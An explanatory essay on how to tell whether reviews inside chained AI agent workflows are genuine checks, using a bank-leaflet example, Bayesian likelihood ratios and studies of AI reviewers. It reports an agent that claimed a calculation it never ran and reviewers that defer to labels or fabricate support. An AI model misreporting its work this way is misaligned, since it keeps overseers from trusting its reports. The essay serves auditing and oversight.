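# Verifying Chained AI Workflows When Intermediate Steps Are Opaque

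## Chained AI workflows and why their steps are hard to inspect

A chained AI workflow passes work through several AI systems in sequence, with each system's output becoming the next one's input. For example, one system gathers sources, another drafts a text from them, and another reviews the draft. Academic groups have built some of the longest publicly known chains. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys "AI scientist" systems that handle research from choosing a problem to writing up the experiment, some of which include an automated reviewer to judge the resulting paper. Businesses are building similar systems into ordinary office work. In both settings, the person at the end often receives little more than a finished text and a word such as "approved", which makes it hard to tell how much work the approval is based on.

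### Agents, tool calls and hand-offs

The parts of such a workflow are language-model agents. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text it receives. In a simple chatbot, the model answers the user's message and the turn ends. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as entering a loop after the user sends one request, making many calls to the model and to its tools before it returns a result.

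A tool call is a request to do something such as search for a phrase, open a file or add up figures. The model writes the request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

An agent can also call another agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one treats another like a tool, sending a prompt and getting back a response, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers. The agent that divides up a job is called the orchestrator, and the agents that receive the parts are its subagents. In Anthropic's Research feature, a lead agent delegates searches to subagents that run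 in parallel. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how 1,000 agents with a shared database reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Developers choose how to divide the work, and Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises them on when to use fewer subagents and move their work back into the main agent.

A chain is such a workflow, and a step is one of its stages, such as research or review. Each step has its own inputs and output, and may involve hundreds of tool calls. A hand-off is the transfer of material from one step to the next, often in shortened form. The trace is the record of the instructions an agent received, the tool calls it made, the results that came back and the messages it sent.

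### A savings leaflet

In this invented example, a bank sets up a chain of three agents to produce a leaflet about a new savings account. An orchestrator starts each step and passes the material from one step to the next.

| Step | Receives | Does | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | The bank's instructions and 40 sources, among them the account's terms, rate tables and deposit-protection rules | Reads the sources | A few pages of notes |
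| Drafting | The instructions and the notes | Writes a leaflet with 60 factual statements | The leaflet |
| Compliance review | The leaflet and 25 rules on advertising savings products | Checks the statements against the rules | "Approved" |

The last row involves most of the work, though the table doesn't show it. Sixty statements and 25 rules make 1,500 possible pairings. In many of them the rule doesn't apply, as when a rule about interest rates is paired with a sentence about branch opening hours, but a person or a system still has to decide which ones to rule out. Rules of this kind usually also require statements to be accurate, and checking that requires the 40 sources, which the compliance agent in this chain never receives.

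The review is a check, meaning any act meant to find errors in a step's output. The result of a check is its verdict, which here is "approved". The bank's marketing manager wants to know whether the check was genuine, which roughly means that the verdict would probably have been different if the leaflet had been wrong. To find out, she would have to look inside the step, and she may well be unable to.

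### Four causes of opacity

An opaque step is one whose workings nobody can inspect in practice. A step can be opaque for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies.

*The intermediate steps were not recorded.* Suppose the bank's software keeps what each agent hands on and deletes the rest when the run ends. The leaflet and the word "approved" survive, but no one can establish whether the compliance agent ever opened rule 17. Running the agent again does not settle the question, because language models can respond differently to the same input. A second run is evidence of how the agent tends to behave, but only weak evidence of what it did in the original run.

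Outsiders are in the same position when a record exists but its owner keeps it private. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working research systems, including a few from fields such as chemistry for contrast. The developers of 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) that another person would need to reproduce a run. Readers of the papers these systems produced can therefore usually study the code but not the run behind a paper. Some of the other developers may well have good records that they have not published.

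*A record exists but is too long to read.* Gritta and colleagues asked three agents how many points the drivers over 28 scored in the Formula One race after the one where Kimi Räikkönen told his team to leave him alone. The agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered correctly and accumulated over 400,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) of text. The agent on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached 750,000 and answered incorrectly. At the common rule of thumb of three English words to four tokens, the shorter record is about 300,000 words long, and reading it to check the answer would take some twenty hours.

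For the leaflet, the research agent's trace would contain the text of 40 sources and every search that led to them. No compliance officer will read that for each leaflet. Gritta and colleagues had a language model answer questions about their traces, because they thought no other method was workable at scale, and compared its answers with human ones. This is sensible, but it adds another AI reviewer whose work someone must be able to trust. Preferring agents that leave short traces would not help. In the Formula One test, a third agent, running on o3-mini, left a relatively short trace partly because it skipped the search for the race calendar and wrote as if it had run a calculation that it never ran.

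*The hand-off kept only a summary.* This loss of detail is deliberate. In a passage that Willison quotes about its Research feature, Anthropic calls compression the essence of search. Each subagent explores its part of the question and condenses what matters most for the lead agent. Otherwise, the lead agent would have to read everything the subagents had read, and there would be little point in having them.

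But the condensing agent decides which details to keep. Suppose one of the bank's 40 sources gives an interest rate of 4% for new customers, for twelve months. The research agent's notes read "rate: 4%". The drafting agent then writes that the account pays 4%, which is faithful to the notes. The compliance agent has a rule that advertisements must state the conditions attached to a rate, but nothing in the leaflet shows that this rate has any. Every agent after the first has handled its input reasonably, yet the leaflet is misleading. This kind of opacity affects the later agents as much as it affects a human auditor, and better record-keeping alone does not fix it, since the full trace of the research step may already be stored on a server.

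*A vendor withholds the intermediate steps.* The bank might rent its compliance agent from a vendor. It sends off the leaflet and receives "approved", perhaps with a paragraph of reasons. The vendor keeps the agent's instructions and tool calls to itself. It may also hide the model's reasoning, the text that the model generates on its way to an answer, or replace it with a summary. Gritta and colleagues could study whole traces because they ran an open-source system themselves. They regard this "white-box" access, to everything the agents did and not only what a user sees, as vital to judging the process. A bank that lacks it could ask for it in the contract. Even then, the reasoning would be weaker evidence than the tool calls because, as Gritta and colleagues note, it is hard to verify that a model's stated reasoning is faithful to how it reached its answer.

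### Two reports with unsupported material

The leaflet is invented, but large firms have sent out documents with similar faults, and two cases from 2025 are well documented. The published accounts do not mention chained agents in either case. The cases are relevant here because each involved a polished text from a firm with a review process, and readers could not tell from the text that the review had gone wrong.

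In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's 237-page final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited works that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, recounts how Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the errors. He read that Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, had written a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field, and he knew at once that something was wrong.

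Letters and emails that DEWR released under freedom-of-information law give more detail. In an enquiry on 22 August, a journalist listed two non-existent books attributed to Crawford, one of which the report cited on five pages. The journalist also pointed to a real article by another scholar, Terry Carney, which the report cited under a false title to support a principle of software design, although Carney's argument was about something else. Deloitte then told Australia's finance department that its staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that the tools had likely contributed to the errors. DEWR had agreed to the use of AI tools for analysing computer code. It complained that Deloitte had apologised for the bad citations without ever telling it that AI was the cause. DEWR had therefore been unable to see the faulty step, and for a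 time did not know it existed.

Deloitte reviewed the report under the direction of its chief risk officer and issued a corrected version on 26 September, but said the findings and recommendations were unaffected. It refunded over A$97,000, which CFO Dive confirmed with the department. On 14 October Deloitte (2025) apologised in a letter from its chief executive and conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". By the firm's own account, then, the report with the false references had not been properly reviewed, and readers could not have known this from the report itself.

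In the other case, KPMG, another of the "Big Four" accounting firms, published a report in October 2025 on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's 45 citations. Five pointed accurately to real sources, 28 had paraphrased titles or other false components, and 12 were too vague to trace. Of the 33 traceable sources, GPTZero's table lists 12 as supporting the claim they were cited for, seven as partly supporting it and 14 as not supporting it. The source cited for a passage on the telecoms company KPN referred to human agents rather than AI agents.

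A citation's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the source supported the claim. GPTZero judged that only one of the five accurate citations fully supported the text, while several citations with garbled titles led to sources that did. A reviewer who only checked that each source existed would have missed much of the false material.

GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it has an interest in findings like these. But the Financial Times asked the organisations concerned about several of the claims, and their replies appear in Swissinfo's reprint of the story, *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*. The bank UBS called the statements about it "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London also disputed the claims about them. A claim about AI agents in Manchester's health service was based on a press release about a tool for lung cancer.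 KPMG removed the report from websites in June 2026 and said it was investigating. By then, trade publications and a large Czech newspaper had repeated material from it.

Less is known about what happened inside KPMG than inside Deloitte. Based on the errors, GPTZero suspects that no human double-checked the citations or claims. KPMG's spokesman commented only on policy, saying that the firm expects its people to validate content and verify sources.

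In both cases, the people who found the errors had more to go on than the document. Rudge knew Crawford's work, and GPTZero looked for the sources. The marketing manager at the invented bank has only the leaflet and the word "approved". She can't tell from that word whether the compliance agent worked through all 25 rules or opened none of them.

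## What makes a check genuine

Before the marketing manager can rely on the word "approved", she needs to know that the review was a genuine check. This means that the reviewer had the relevant evidence and would probably have reached a different verdict if the work had been wrong.

A genuine check can be broken into four conditions, and a check that meets only three can still let a bad leaflet through. The reviewer must have access to the evidence that would reveal an error. It must have read the material due for review (coverage). Its verdicts must differ between sound and faulty work (discrimination). A fail must change what the bank releases (consequence).

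### How each condition can fail alone

The bank's chain fails because the compliance agent has no access to the sources. However well it applies the 25 rules, it cannot discover that the 4% rate is limited to twelve months. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in four language models that were asked whether short extracts from programs contained a memory fault. Depending on the model, 19–34% of the answers relied on claims about code or conventions outside the extract. One model called an extract safe, citing an "accepted kernel convention". The convention may well exist, but the model was given nothing that could have shown it did not.

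Even with all 40 sources, the compliance agent fails on coverage if it stops after checking 15 of the leaflet's 60 statements. If the leaflet contains one false statement, equally likely to be any of the 60, the agent has at least a 75% chance of missing it, however carefully it reads.

Discrimination fails when the agent receives and opens everything but approves every leaflet regardless, even though its trace might look exemplary. Hu and colleagues tested for this failure with 64 pairs of functions, each made up of a faulty function and its repaired version. The four models called both versions faulty in 33–58% of the pairs. Anyone who saw only the faulty versions would have credited the models with a catch in each of those pairs. An agent that approves everything makes the opposite error but has the same defect, because its verdict does not depend on whether the fault is there.

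Finally, the agent may find the missing condition and return "fail", but the leaflet may still go to the printer because the orchestrator waits for the review step to finish and never reads the result.

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, describes a medical scandal that involved both coverage and consequence. From 2007 to 2010, Duke University ran clinical trials of a model by Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins that purported to predict which chemotherapy would suit a patient. Researchers validate such a model by holding back some of the data and testing whether the model predicts it. According to a student who raised the alarm, the developers had removed over half the samples and kept only those the model fitted best. This is worse than skipping samples at random, because the removed samples were the most likely to expose the fault. Two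 researchers at another cancer centre, Baggerly and Coombes, kept the held-back data properly separate and found that the model predicted no better than chance. Their check was sound, but it did not stop the trials. Medical journals were reluctant to publish it, and the trials closed only when it emerged that Potti had exaggerated the honours on his CV.

Access, coverage and discrimination overlap, since an agent that lacks a source or skips a page cannot tell true statements from false ones there. They are still worth separating because an auditor can often establish access and coverage from the record of a single run, but usually needs many leaflets to measure discrimination, which concerns what the agent would have done with a different leaflet.

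### How much a pass is worth

Some checks discriminate better than others, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the difference matters. Suppose 30% of the bank's leaflets break a rule, and the bank can choose between two checks. Both pass 95% of sound leaflets, but check A passes 20% of faulty leaflets and check B passes 85%. In a batch of 1,000 leaflets, 300 are faulty and 700 are sound.

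| | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty leaflets that pass | 20% of 300 = 60 | 85% of 300 = 255 |
| Sound leaflets that pass | 95% of 700 = 665 | 95% of 700 = 665 |
| All leaflets that pass | 725 | 920 |
| Chance that a leaflet is faulty after a pass | 60 / 725 = 8.3% | 255 / 920 = 27.7% |

A pass from check A cuts the chance of a fault from 30% to 8.3%. A pass from check B cuts it only to 27.7%, so the manager learns very little from it.

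The table is Bayes' rule in whole numbers. Written as a formula, it is:

P(faulty | pass) = P(pass | faulty) × P(faulty) / [P(pass | faulty) × P(faulty) + P(pass | sound) × P(sound)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(pass | faulty) is the probability that a faulty leaflet passes. For check A, P(faulty | pass) is 0.20 × 0.30 / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.70), or 0.06 / 0.725.

A second way of writing the rule separates what the check contributes from what the manager knew already. It uses odds, the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault:

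odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

*The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) explains that the likelihood ratio is how many times more (or less) likely a test result is in people with a disease than in people without it. For a leaflet that passes, it is P(pass | faulty) divided by P(pass | sound). Check A has a ratio of 0.20 / 0.95, or 0.21, and check B has one of 0.85 / 0.95, or 0.89. Before the review, the odds that a leaflet is faulty are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying these odds by each check's ratio gives 0.09 (a probability of 8.3%) after a pass from check A and 0.38 (27.7%) after a pass from check B. An agent that approves everything has a ratio of exactly 1, so its approval leaves the odds unchanged.

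The likelihood ratio for a fail is 0.80 / 0.05, or 16, for check A and 0.15 / 0.05, or 3, for check B. Of the 80 leaflets that check B fails, 45 are faulty, which is 56%. Its fails are therefore worth investigating, even though a pass is almost no evidence that a leaflet is sound. A manager who once saw check B catch a bad leaflet could easily put too much trust in the leaflets it approved.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide too. Check B is right about 710 of the 1,000 leaflets, but a check that approved every leaflet would be right about 700.

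### Severe testing

The idea that a pass counts only if a fail was a real possibility predates AI review. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote of "severe" tests, though in Mayo's view he never defined the term adequately. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets out two requirements for data to support a hypothesis. The hypothesis must pass the test by agreeing with the data, and it must be highly probable that it would not have passed so well if it were false.

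For the bank, the hypothesis is that the leaflet breaks no rule. The word "approved" agrees with that hypothesis, so the agreement requirement is met. Whether a faulty leaflet was unlikely to pass depends on the reviewer and can't be judged from the word alone. Check A would have failed a faulty leaflet 80% of the time, and check B only 15% of the time. Mayo uses the phrase "bad evidence, no test" for the extreme case, in which a method was practically guaranteed to find agreement.

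Severity and likelihood ratios rank two checks like these the same way, but they differ when the bank can choose which results to report. Suppose its staff rerun check A on a leaflet until it passes, up to five times. A faulty leaflet passes any single run 20% of the time, but if the runs are independent, the chance of at least one pass in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Almost every sound leaflet also passes at least once. A manager who sees only the final "approved" and applies check A's ratio will put the chance of a fault at 8.3%, when the actual chance is about 22%. A Bayesian can correct for this if she knows about the earlier runs. Mayo objects to methods that weigh only the probability of the observed data under two rival hypotheses. She argues that people using such methods can find strong evidence for a claim even though little has been done to rule out its flaws.

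She also objects to using the base rate, here the 30% of leaflets that break a rule, to judge a single claim. In *How Not to Corrupt Power* (2018), a later chapter of her book, she accepts calculations like the one above for screening luggage at airports, but denies that they show how well tested any particular hypothesis is. The leaflet example supports her objection. If only 5% of leaflets broke a rule, a pass from check B would leave a 4.5% chance of a fault, lower than the chance left by a pass from check A when the base rate was 30%. But check B would have barely reduced the chance of a fault, and the leaflet would probably be sound because most leaflets are.

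The bank needs the base rate to estimate how many bad leaflets reach customers. To judge whether the review was an effective check on this leaflet, it needs to know how likely a fail would have been if the leaflet had been wrong.

### Three awkward reviewers

An experienced compliance officer glances at the leaflet and says something is wrong with the rate, though she cannot name a rule it breaks. Her check is genuine by the definition above if she has such hunches much more often about faulty leaflets than about sound ones. Her evidence comes from memory, as Chris Rudge's did when he read Deloitte's report.

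The statistician Ronald Fisher treated a similar skill in the same way. Mayo recounts that in the 1920s Muriel Bristol-Roach refused a cup of tea from him because he had poured the milk first, and he devised a test of whether she could taste the difference. The test put the two kinds of cup in random order and did not require her to explain her method. Getting nine out of 16 right would have been weak evidence of skill, because someone who guesses does at least that well 40% of the time. She got every cup right. Nobody else can inspect the compliance officer's intuition, so until someone tests it as Fisher tested Bristol-Roach's, the bank has no better grounds for trusting it than for trusting the word "approved".

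Another reviewer has all 40 sources and reads every line, but someone has sent her last month's draft. Her check could still catch faults that both versions share. It can't catch errors the drafting agent has introduced since, because they could not have affected her verdict. Her attempt to find flaws is sincere, but Mayo notes that a sincere attempt is not enough for severity. An auditor who finds hours of careful work in a trace should still confirm which file the reviewer opened.

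The hardest case is a reviewer who is right for the wrong reason. Hu and colleagues give an example in which a program releases a block of memory and then uses it again, a fault called use-after-free. The model correctly reported a use-after-free. But an out-of-date comment in the code led it to assume that an early function released the memory, so it blamed a harmless line and missed the real fault further down. A programmer who trusted the explanation would have fixed the wrong line.

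The verdict was correct, but it would probably have been the same for sound code, because the misleading comment would still be there after a proper repair. If so, the check did not distinguish faulty code from sound code, and the model was right by luck. If the verdict had changed after the repair, the check would have been useful for detecting the fault, even with a bad explanation. Anyone who means to act on the explanation needs to check it separately. Hu and colleagues found fabricated or unverifiable claims alongside roughly 60% of correct verdicts, though their breakdown suggests large differences between models. Only one of the four models often cited outside knowledge, such as published bug reports, and 61% of those claims were wrong.

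### Genuine for one error, empty for another

Even a spelling checker meets the definition of a reviewer. It checks every word of the text against a dictionary, and it flags "intrest" but not "interest". It is an excellent check for misspellings, but its likelihood ratio for wrong rates is 1, because it passes "the account pays 14%" as readily as "the account pays 4%".

It makes little sense to call a check genuine without saying which errors it can catch, mainly because different errors show up in different evidence. A reviewer can spot a misspelling by reading the leaflet alone, but has to compare the leaflet with its source to find a wrong rate. A missing condition is harder still to catch because there is no faulty phrase to notice, so the reviewer must already have an idea of what the leaflet should contain.

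A checker's instructions matter as well as its evidence. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a language model looked for missing premises in chains of reasoning and caught 31% with a generic prompt, but 79% with one that listed types of error. The false-alarm rate was 20% with both prompts. The likelihood ratio of a pass was therefore 0.69 / 0.80, or 0.86, with the generic prompt, about as weak as check B. With the list it was 0.21 / 0.80, or 0.26, close to check A. The wording of the prompt made little difference to how well the model detected contradictions and fabrications.

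A single catch rate can hide which kinds of errors a check misses. If 90 of the 100 errors in a batch of leaflets are misspellings and 10 are wrong rates, a spelling checker may catch 90% of the errors but none of the wrong rates, which are the ones that would get the bank into trouble. The manager would learn more from an "approved" for each rule, with the passage the agent relied on, than from one "approved" for the whole leaflet.

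### Whether pattern-matching can count as checking

Suppose the compliance agent has learned that leaflets with a paragraph beginning "Terms apply" are usually compliant, so it approves those and fails the rest without comparing any of them with the rules. This is pattern-matching, which means judging a text by features that tend to accompany soundness or faults, without determining whether the fault itself is there. It might work well for some years, because careless human drafters tended to leave out both the paragraph and the conditions.

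If discrimination is all that matters, the agent was checking the leaflets during those years. Durán (2025) gives this view a philosophical basis in *Beyond transparency*, arguing that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output without tracing its inner workings if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. This view has much in its favor. It is how Fisher treated Bristol-Roach, and it spares the bank from having to determine what happens inside a language model.

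But Durán does not accept a high score as proof of reliability, which he thinks also depends on sound methods, expert knowledge and scientific practice. He discusses a 2016 system that sorted about 1,850 photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with about 95% accuracy. When its developers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently learned some real difference between the two original sets of photographs. Durán denies that this justified anyone in judging a person to be a criminal from his face.

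In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue for examining a model's method. They imagine a doctor who consults a model with a 95% benchmark score about an unusual patient. She wants to know the model's record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which she is still trying to identify. They accept that some pattern-matching follows the real structure of a subject and deserves trust.

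Researchers can sometimes tell whether a model used the relevant concept or merely associated words. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which the model Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a pregnant woman's symptoms and suggested asking about visual disturbances. The experimenters found an internal representation of preeclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy, between the symptoms and the suggestion. When they suppressed it, the model's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis. This showed that the model had used the concept of the disease to reach its original suggestion. A bank that rents its AI reviewer from a vendor doesn't have the access to the model's internals that such a test requires. Even with that access, this experiment supports trust only for that type of diagnosis in that type of case.

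The two sides differ less than they seem to. *Grounds for trust* (2019), an earlier statement of Durán's position, states the core idea that a process reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, all else being equal. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as similar. If a pattern-matching reviewer discriminates well on the range of errors it was tested on, it is doing genuine checking within that range, and it seems pedantic to deny this. The reviewer's method matters because it determines how far the result extends beyond that range. When the bank replaces its human drafters with an agent that puts "Terms apply" in every leaflet, the reviewer's shortcut stops working, even though the reviewer hasn't changed. Chains are especially vulnerable to this because a change to any step can alter what later steps receive.

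We can learn about a method without seeing inside it. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse known as Clever Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and a commission of experts vouched for him. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tried questioners who did not know the answers. Hans failed, because he had been reading cues in the questioner's posture. Pfungst's test worked because arithmetic and the shortcut would produce different results. The bank could test its compliance agent the same way, by giving it a leaflet that includes the "Terms apply" paragraph but omits the twelve-month limit.

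## How pattern-matching passes for review

The "Terms apply" shortcut is only one way a review can look complete without testing the content. Research on AI reviewers points to at least five. Most of that research is on models that grade research papers or fact-check claims, and many of those models are at least a year behind the best now available. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a shortcut exists than of how often a current compliance agent would take it.

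### Judging form in place of substance

A leaflet with a neat rate table, footnotes and sober wording looks like the compliant leaflets a model was trained on, even if its facts are wrong.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, tested for this with 600 research ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences. A language model rewrote each idea in several styles, such as wordier or more confident ones, without changing its content. It also changed the content to produce a "hollow" version that kept the persuasive tone but lost the supporting substance, a "flawed" version with a logical weakness, and an "enriched" version with more substance than the original.

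Four general-purpose models then scored the ideas and, on average, gave the stronger one the higher score in only 50% of pairs, with ties counting as failures. When the weaker idea was worded more persuasively, they did so in only 55% of pairs. Depending on the background reading it received, Qwen3.5-4B recognised the stronger idea in 70–86% of pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B in 2–30%. Asking the models to consider the influence of style before scoring raised the averages only from 50% to 55% and from 55% to 57%.

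### Recalling what a source usually says

The bank's 40 sources include the deposit-protection rules, and a language model's training data probably included similar rules. If the protection limit changed last month, an agent that relies on what it learned in training will approve the old figure, even if it has been given the new rules.

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fact-checking models depend on the evidence they cite. Each model read a claim and a set of sentences, gave a verdict and cited the sentences behind it. The experimenters deleted those sentences and asked again, up to four times. A model that relied on the evidence should have switched to "not enough information". On claims about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its original accuracy after the first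 deletion and 22% after the fourth. The first figure probably overstates the problem, because the remaining sentences sometimes supported the claim too.

Ordinary accuracy scores do not reveal this pattern-matching. Deng and colleagues trained the same small model in two ways, and both versions gave the right verdict on about 96% of the claims. When the cited evidence was removed, the version with standard training kept 89% of that accuracy, while the version also trained on examples with missing evidence kept 1%.

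*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a lower rate for two judge models that received only evidence written for other claims. The smaller model still reached a firm verdict on 43 of 300 claims, and the larger one on 21. Most of these verdicts matched what the same model had concluded from the right evidence.

### Confirming that an item is present

Many advertising rules require a leaflet to state certain information, such as the interest rate or the deposit-protection limit. An agent can mark the rule on the limit as met when it finds a sentence that mentions one, whether or not the figure is right. It might also accept "Terms apply" as a statement of the conditions on the 4% rate.

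No one seems to have directly measured how often AI reviewers make this mistake. The closest evidence is about citations. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) had models answer questions from source passages, then replaced a fact in those passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked again. A model that repeated the original fact must have drawn on memory. This happened in 1.2–15.7% of classifiable answers, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the answers from memory still had a citation, although no passage now contained the fact. A reviewer who only checked that every claim had a citation would have passed nearly all of these answers.

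Abbas and colleagues compared claims with their cited passages using a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another. The model did no better than chance at separating answers based on the passages from answers that weren't, although the comparison should have revealed the mismatch.

Developers also build presence checks deliberately. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) trained an AI reviewer of research papers partly by rewarding any review that had a summary, a strength, a weakness and an overall score, and used other rewards for the quality of the content. Such a check is harmless unless someone later mistakes it for a check on whether a reported weakness is real.

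### Accepting an earlier "verified" label

In a chain, an agent can also skip review by relying on an earlier step's verdict. If the research agent's notes contain "rate: 4% (verified)", the compliance agent may accept the rate without checking it, even if it has the source.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied this with internet standards, which newer documents often replace. Four models reviewed answers that cited an out-of-date standard. The models saw the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents, which were usually enough to infer the replacement. In some runs they also saw a line from a register of replacements. The researchers had deleted half of the register's entries, so it listed 24 replaced standards as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 errors each model caught.

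| Model | Documents only | With the register's "in force" | Same line, headed as an unverified note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 |

Trusting a register can work well when it is complete. Every model then caught all or nearly all of the errors, but a simple lookup would have too, and the reason to use a model for review is to catch what the lookup misses. Labeling the line as an unverified note led three of the models to catch most of the errors they had missed when they trusted the register, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly reported 10 of 48 standards as replaced when a newer document had only updated them, compared with none when it trusted the register. It seems to have gone back to ignoring the register instead of weighing it against the documents.

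Seeing an earlier verdict can also make review less accurate in compliance work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) used data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 items an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 22% of them when it saw no earlier label, but only 11% when it saw the wrong one. The study also attached wrong labels to items the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1 adopted the wrong label in 17 of the 167 cases it judged correctly without one. The labels came with details about earlier attempts, which may account for part of the effect.

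Warning the reviewer to disregard the earlier verdict helped with some of these items, but not in a separate test with numerical scores. Keeping earlier verdicts out of the reviewer's input is simpler.

### Issuing stock criticisms

Criticism makes a review look diligent, even when it is too generic to show that the reviewer read the work. For example, "The leaflet could explain the conditions more clearly" would fit almost any leaflet.

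*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports how often such phrases, including requests for "real-world datasets" and complaints about computational cost, appeared in reviews of machine-learning papers. Each phrase appeared in 9 to 37 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 2 to 24 of 50 by a Qwen model and 0 to 8 of 50 by a GPT model. No phrase appeared in more than 14 of 192 human reviews, or 7%. The GPT model's most common phrase appeared in 16% of its reviews, about twice the rate of the most common phrase in the human reviews.

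These counts do not show that the criticisms were wrong, since plenty of papers do lack real-world data. The same doubt applies to *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), which compares the problems that different reviewers raise about the same paper. At one large conference in 2026–2027, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs. AI reviewers may share a stock of complaints, or they may notice the same real faults. A more direct test would be to show someone the review and two leaflets and ask which leaflet the review is about.

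### A matched pair

The bank can test its agent as Pfungst tested Clever Hans, by giving it a matched pair: two versions of a document that differ in only one respect. Reversing a statement while keeping its style should change the verdict, as should swapping the source for one that contradicts the leaflet. Removing the source should change the verdict to "not verified". Changing only the drafter's name or the layout should leave the verdict the same.

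For the leaflet, the pair could be:

> Version A: New customers earn 4%. This rate ends after twelve months. Terms apply.
>
> Version B: New customers earn 4%. This rate continues after twelve months. Terms apply.

The real source supports version A. The bank would put each version into an otherwise identical leaflet and ask the compliance agent to review it. It would also have to give the agent the sources, which the existing chain does not provide. Then it would repeat the test with an altered source, in which the rate continues after twelve months.

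| A, real source | B, real source | A, altered source | B, altered source | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | The agent compared the sentence with the source |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | The agent relied on what such accounts usually offer |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Neither the sentence nor the source affected the verdict |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | The agent objected to something all four share, or fails everything |

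Introductory rates usually do end, so an agent could get the first two leaflets right from general knowledge alone. The source is altered to catch this, as the second row shows. An agent that passed or failed each leaflet by coin flip would produce the first row once in 16 attempts on average, so the bank needs several pairs about different statements.

The agent's reasons also need checking, because an agent that fails version B for its small print has not caught the error. Shah and colleagues counted a catch only when the model named the right document and said that a newer one had replaced it. They also checked the reasons behind false alarms. Given only the documents, Gemini complained about 22 of 48 answers that correctly cited the new standard, but it never called that standard out of date.

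Two further runs would test for other shortcuts. In one, the bank would add "verified" to the notes on version B. If the agent then passes a leaflet it failed before, it is deferring to the label. In the other, the bank would move version A's text into a box at the top of the page and put another drafter's name on it. These changes should not affect the agent's verdict.

Consistent scores across writing styles are worth little unless the reviewer also scores stronger ideas above weaker ones. OpenReviewer, one model that Ji and colleagues examined, hardly changed its scores when the style changed, provided it had some background literature to read. But in the same setting it gave almost everything the same score and never scored the stronger idea above the weaker one.

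### Automatic reviewers and broken logic

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, ran a large test of this kind. They had a language model edit 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing to break the link between each paper's results and its claims. Some edits presented a correlation as a cause or dropped a condition from a finding. Others added an unsupported result to a conclusion, or weakened a result so that the conclusion no longer followed. This produced 391 flawed versions. Another 540 versions had only surface changes, such as British spelling, small grammatical errors or a different layout.

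A dozen automatic reviewers, including GPT-4.1 and models trained on past peer reviews, assessed the original papers and the altered versions. Dycke and Gurevych compared how many comments were about the paper's soundness, how positive the comments were and what score the paper received. For every reviewer, the broken logic had no significantly greater effect on any of these measures than the surface changes did.

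The reviewers may still have noticed some flaws, but their reviews were so unstable that occasional catches could easily be missed. After a surface change, only 27–57% of the points made in either review appeared in both, depending on the reviewer.

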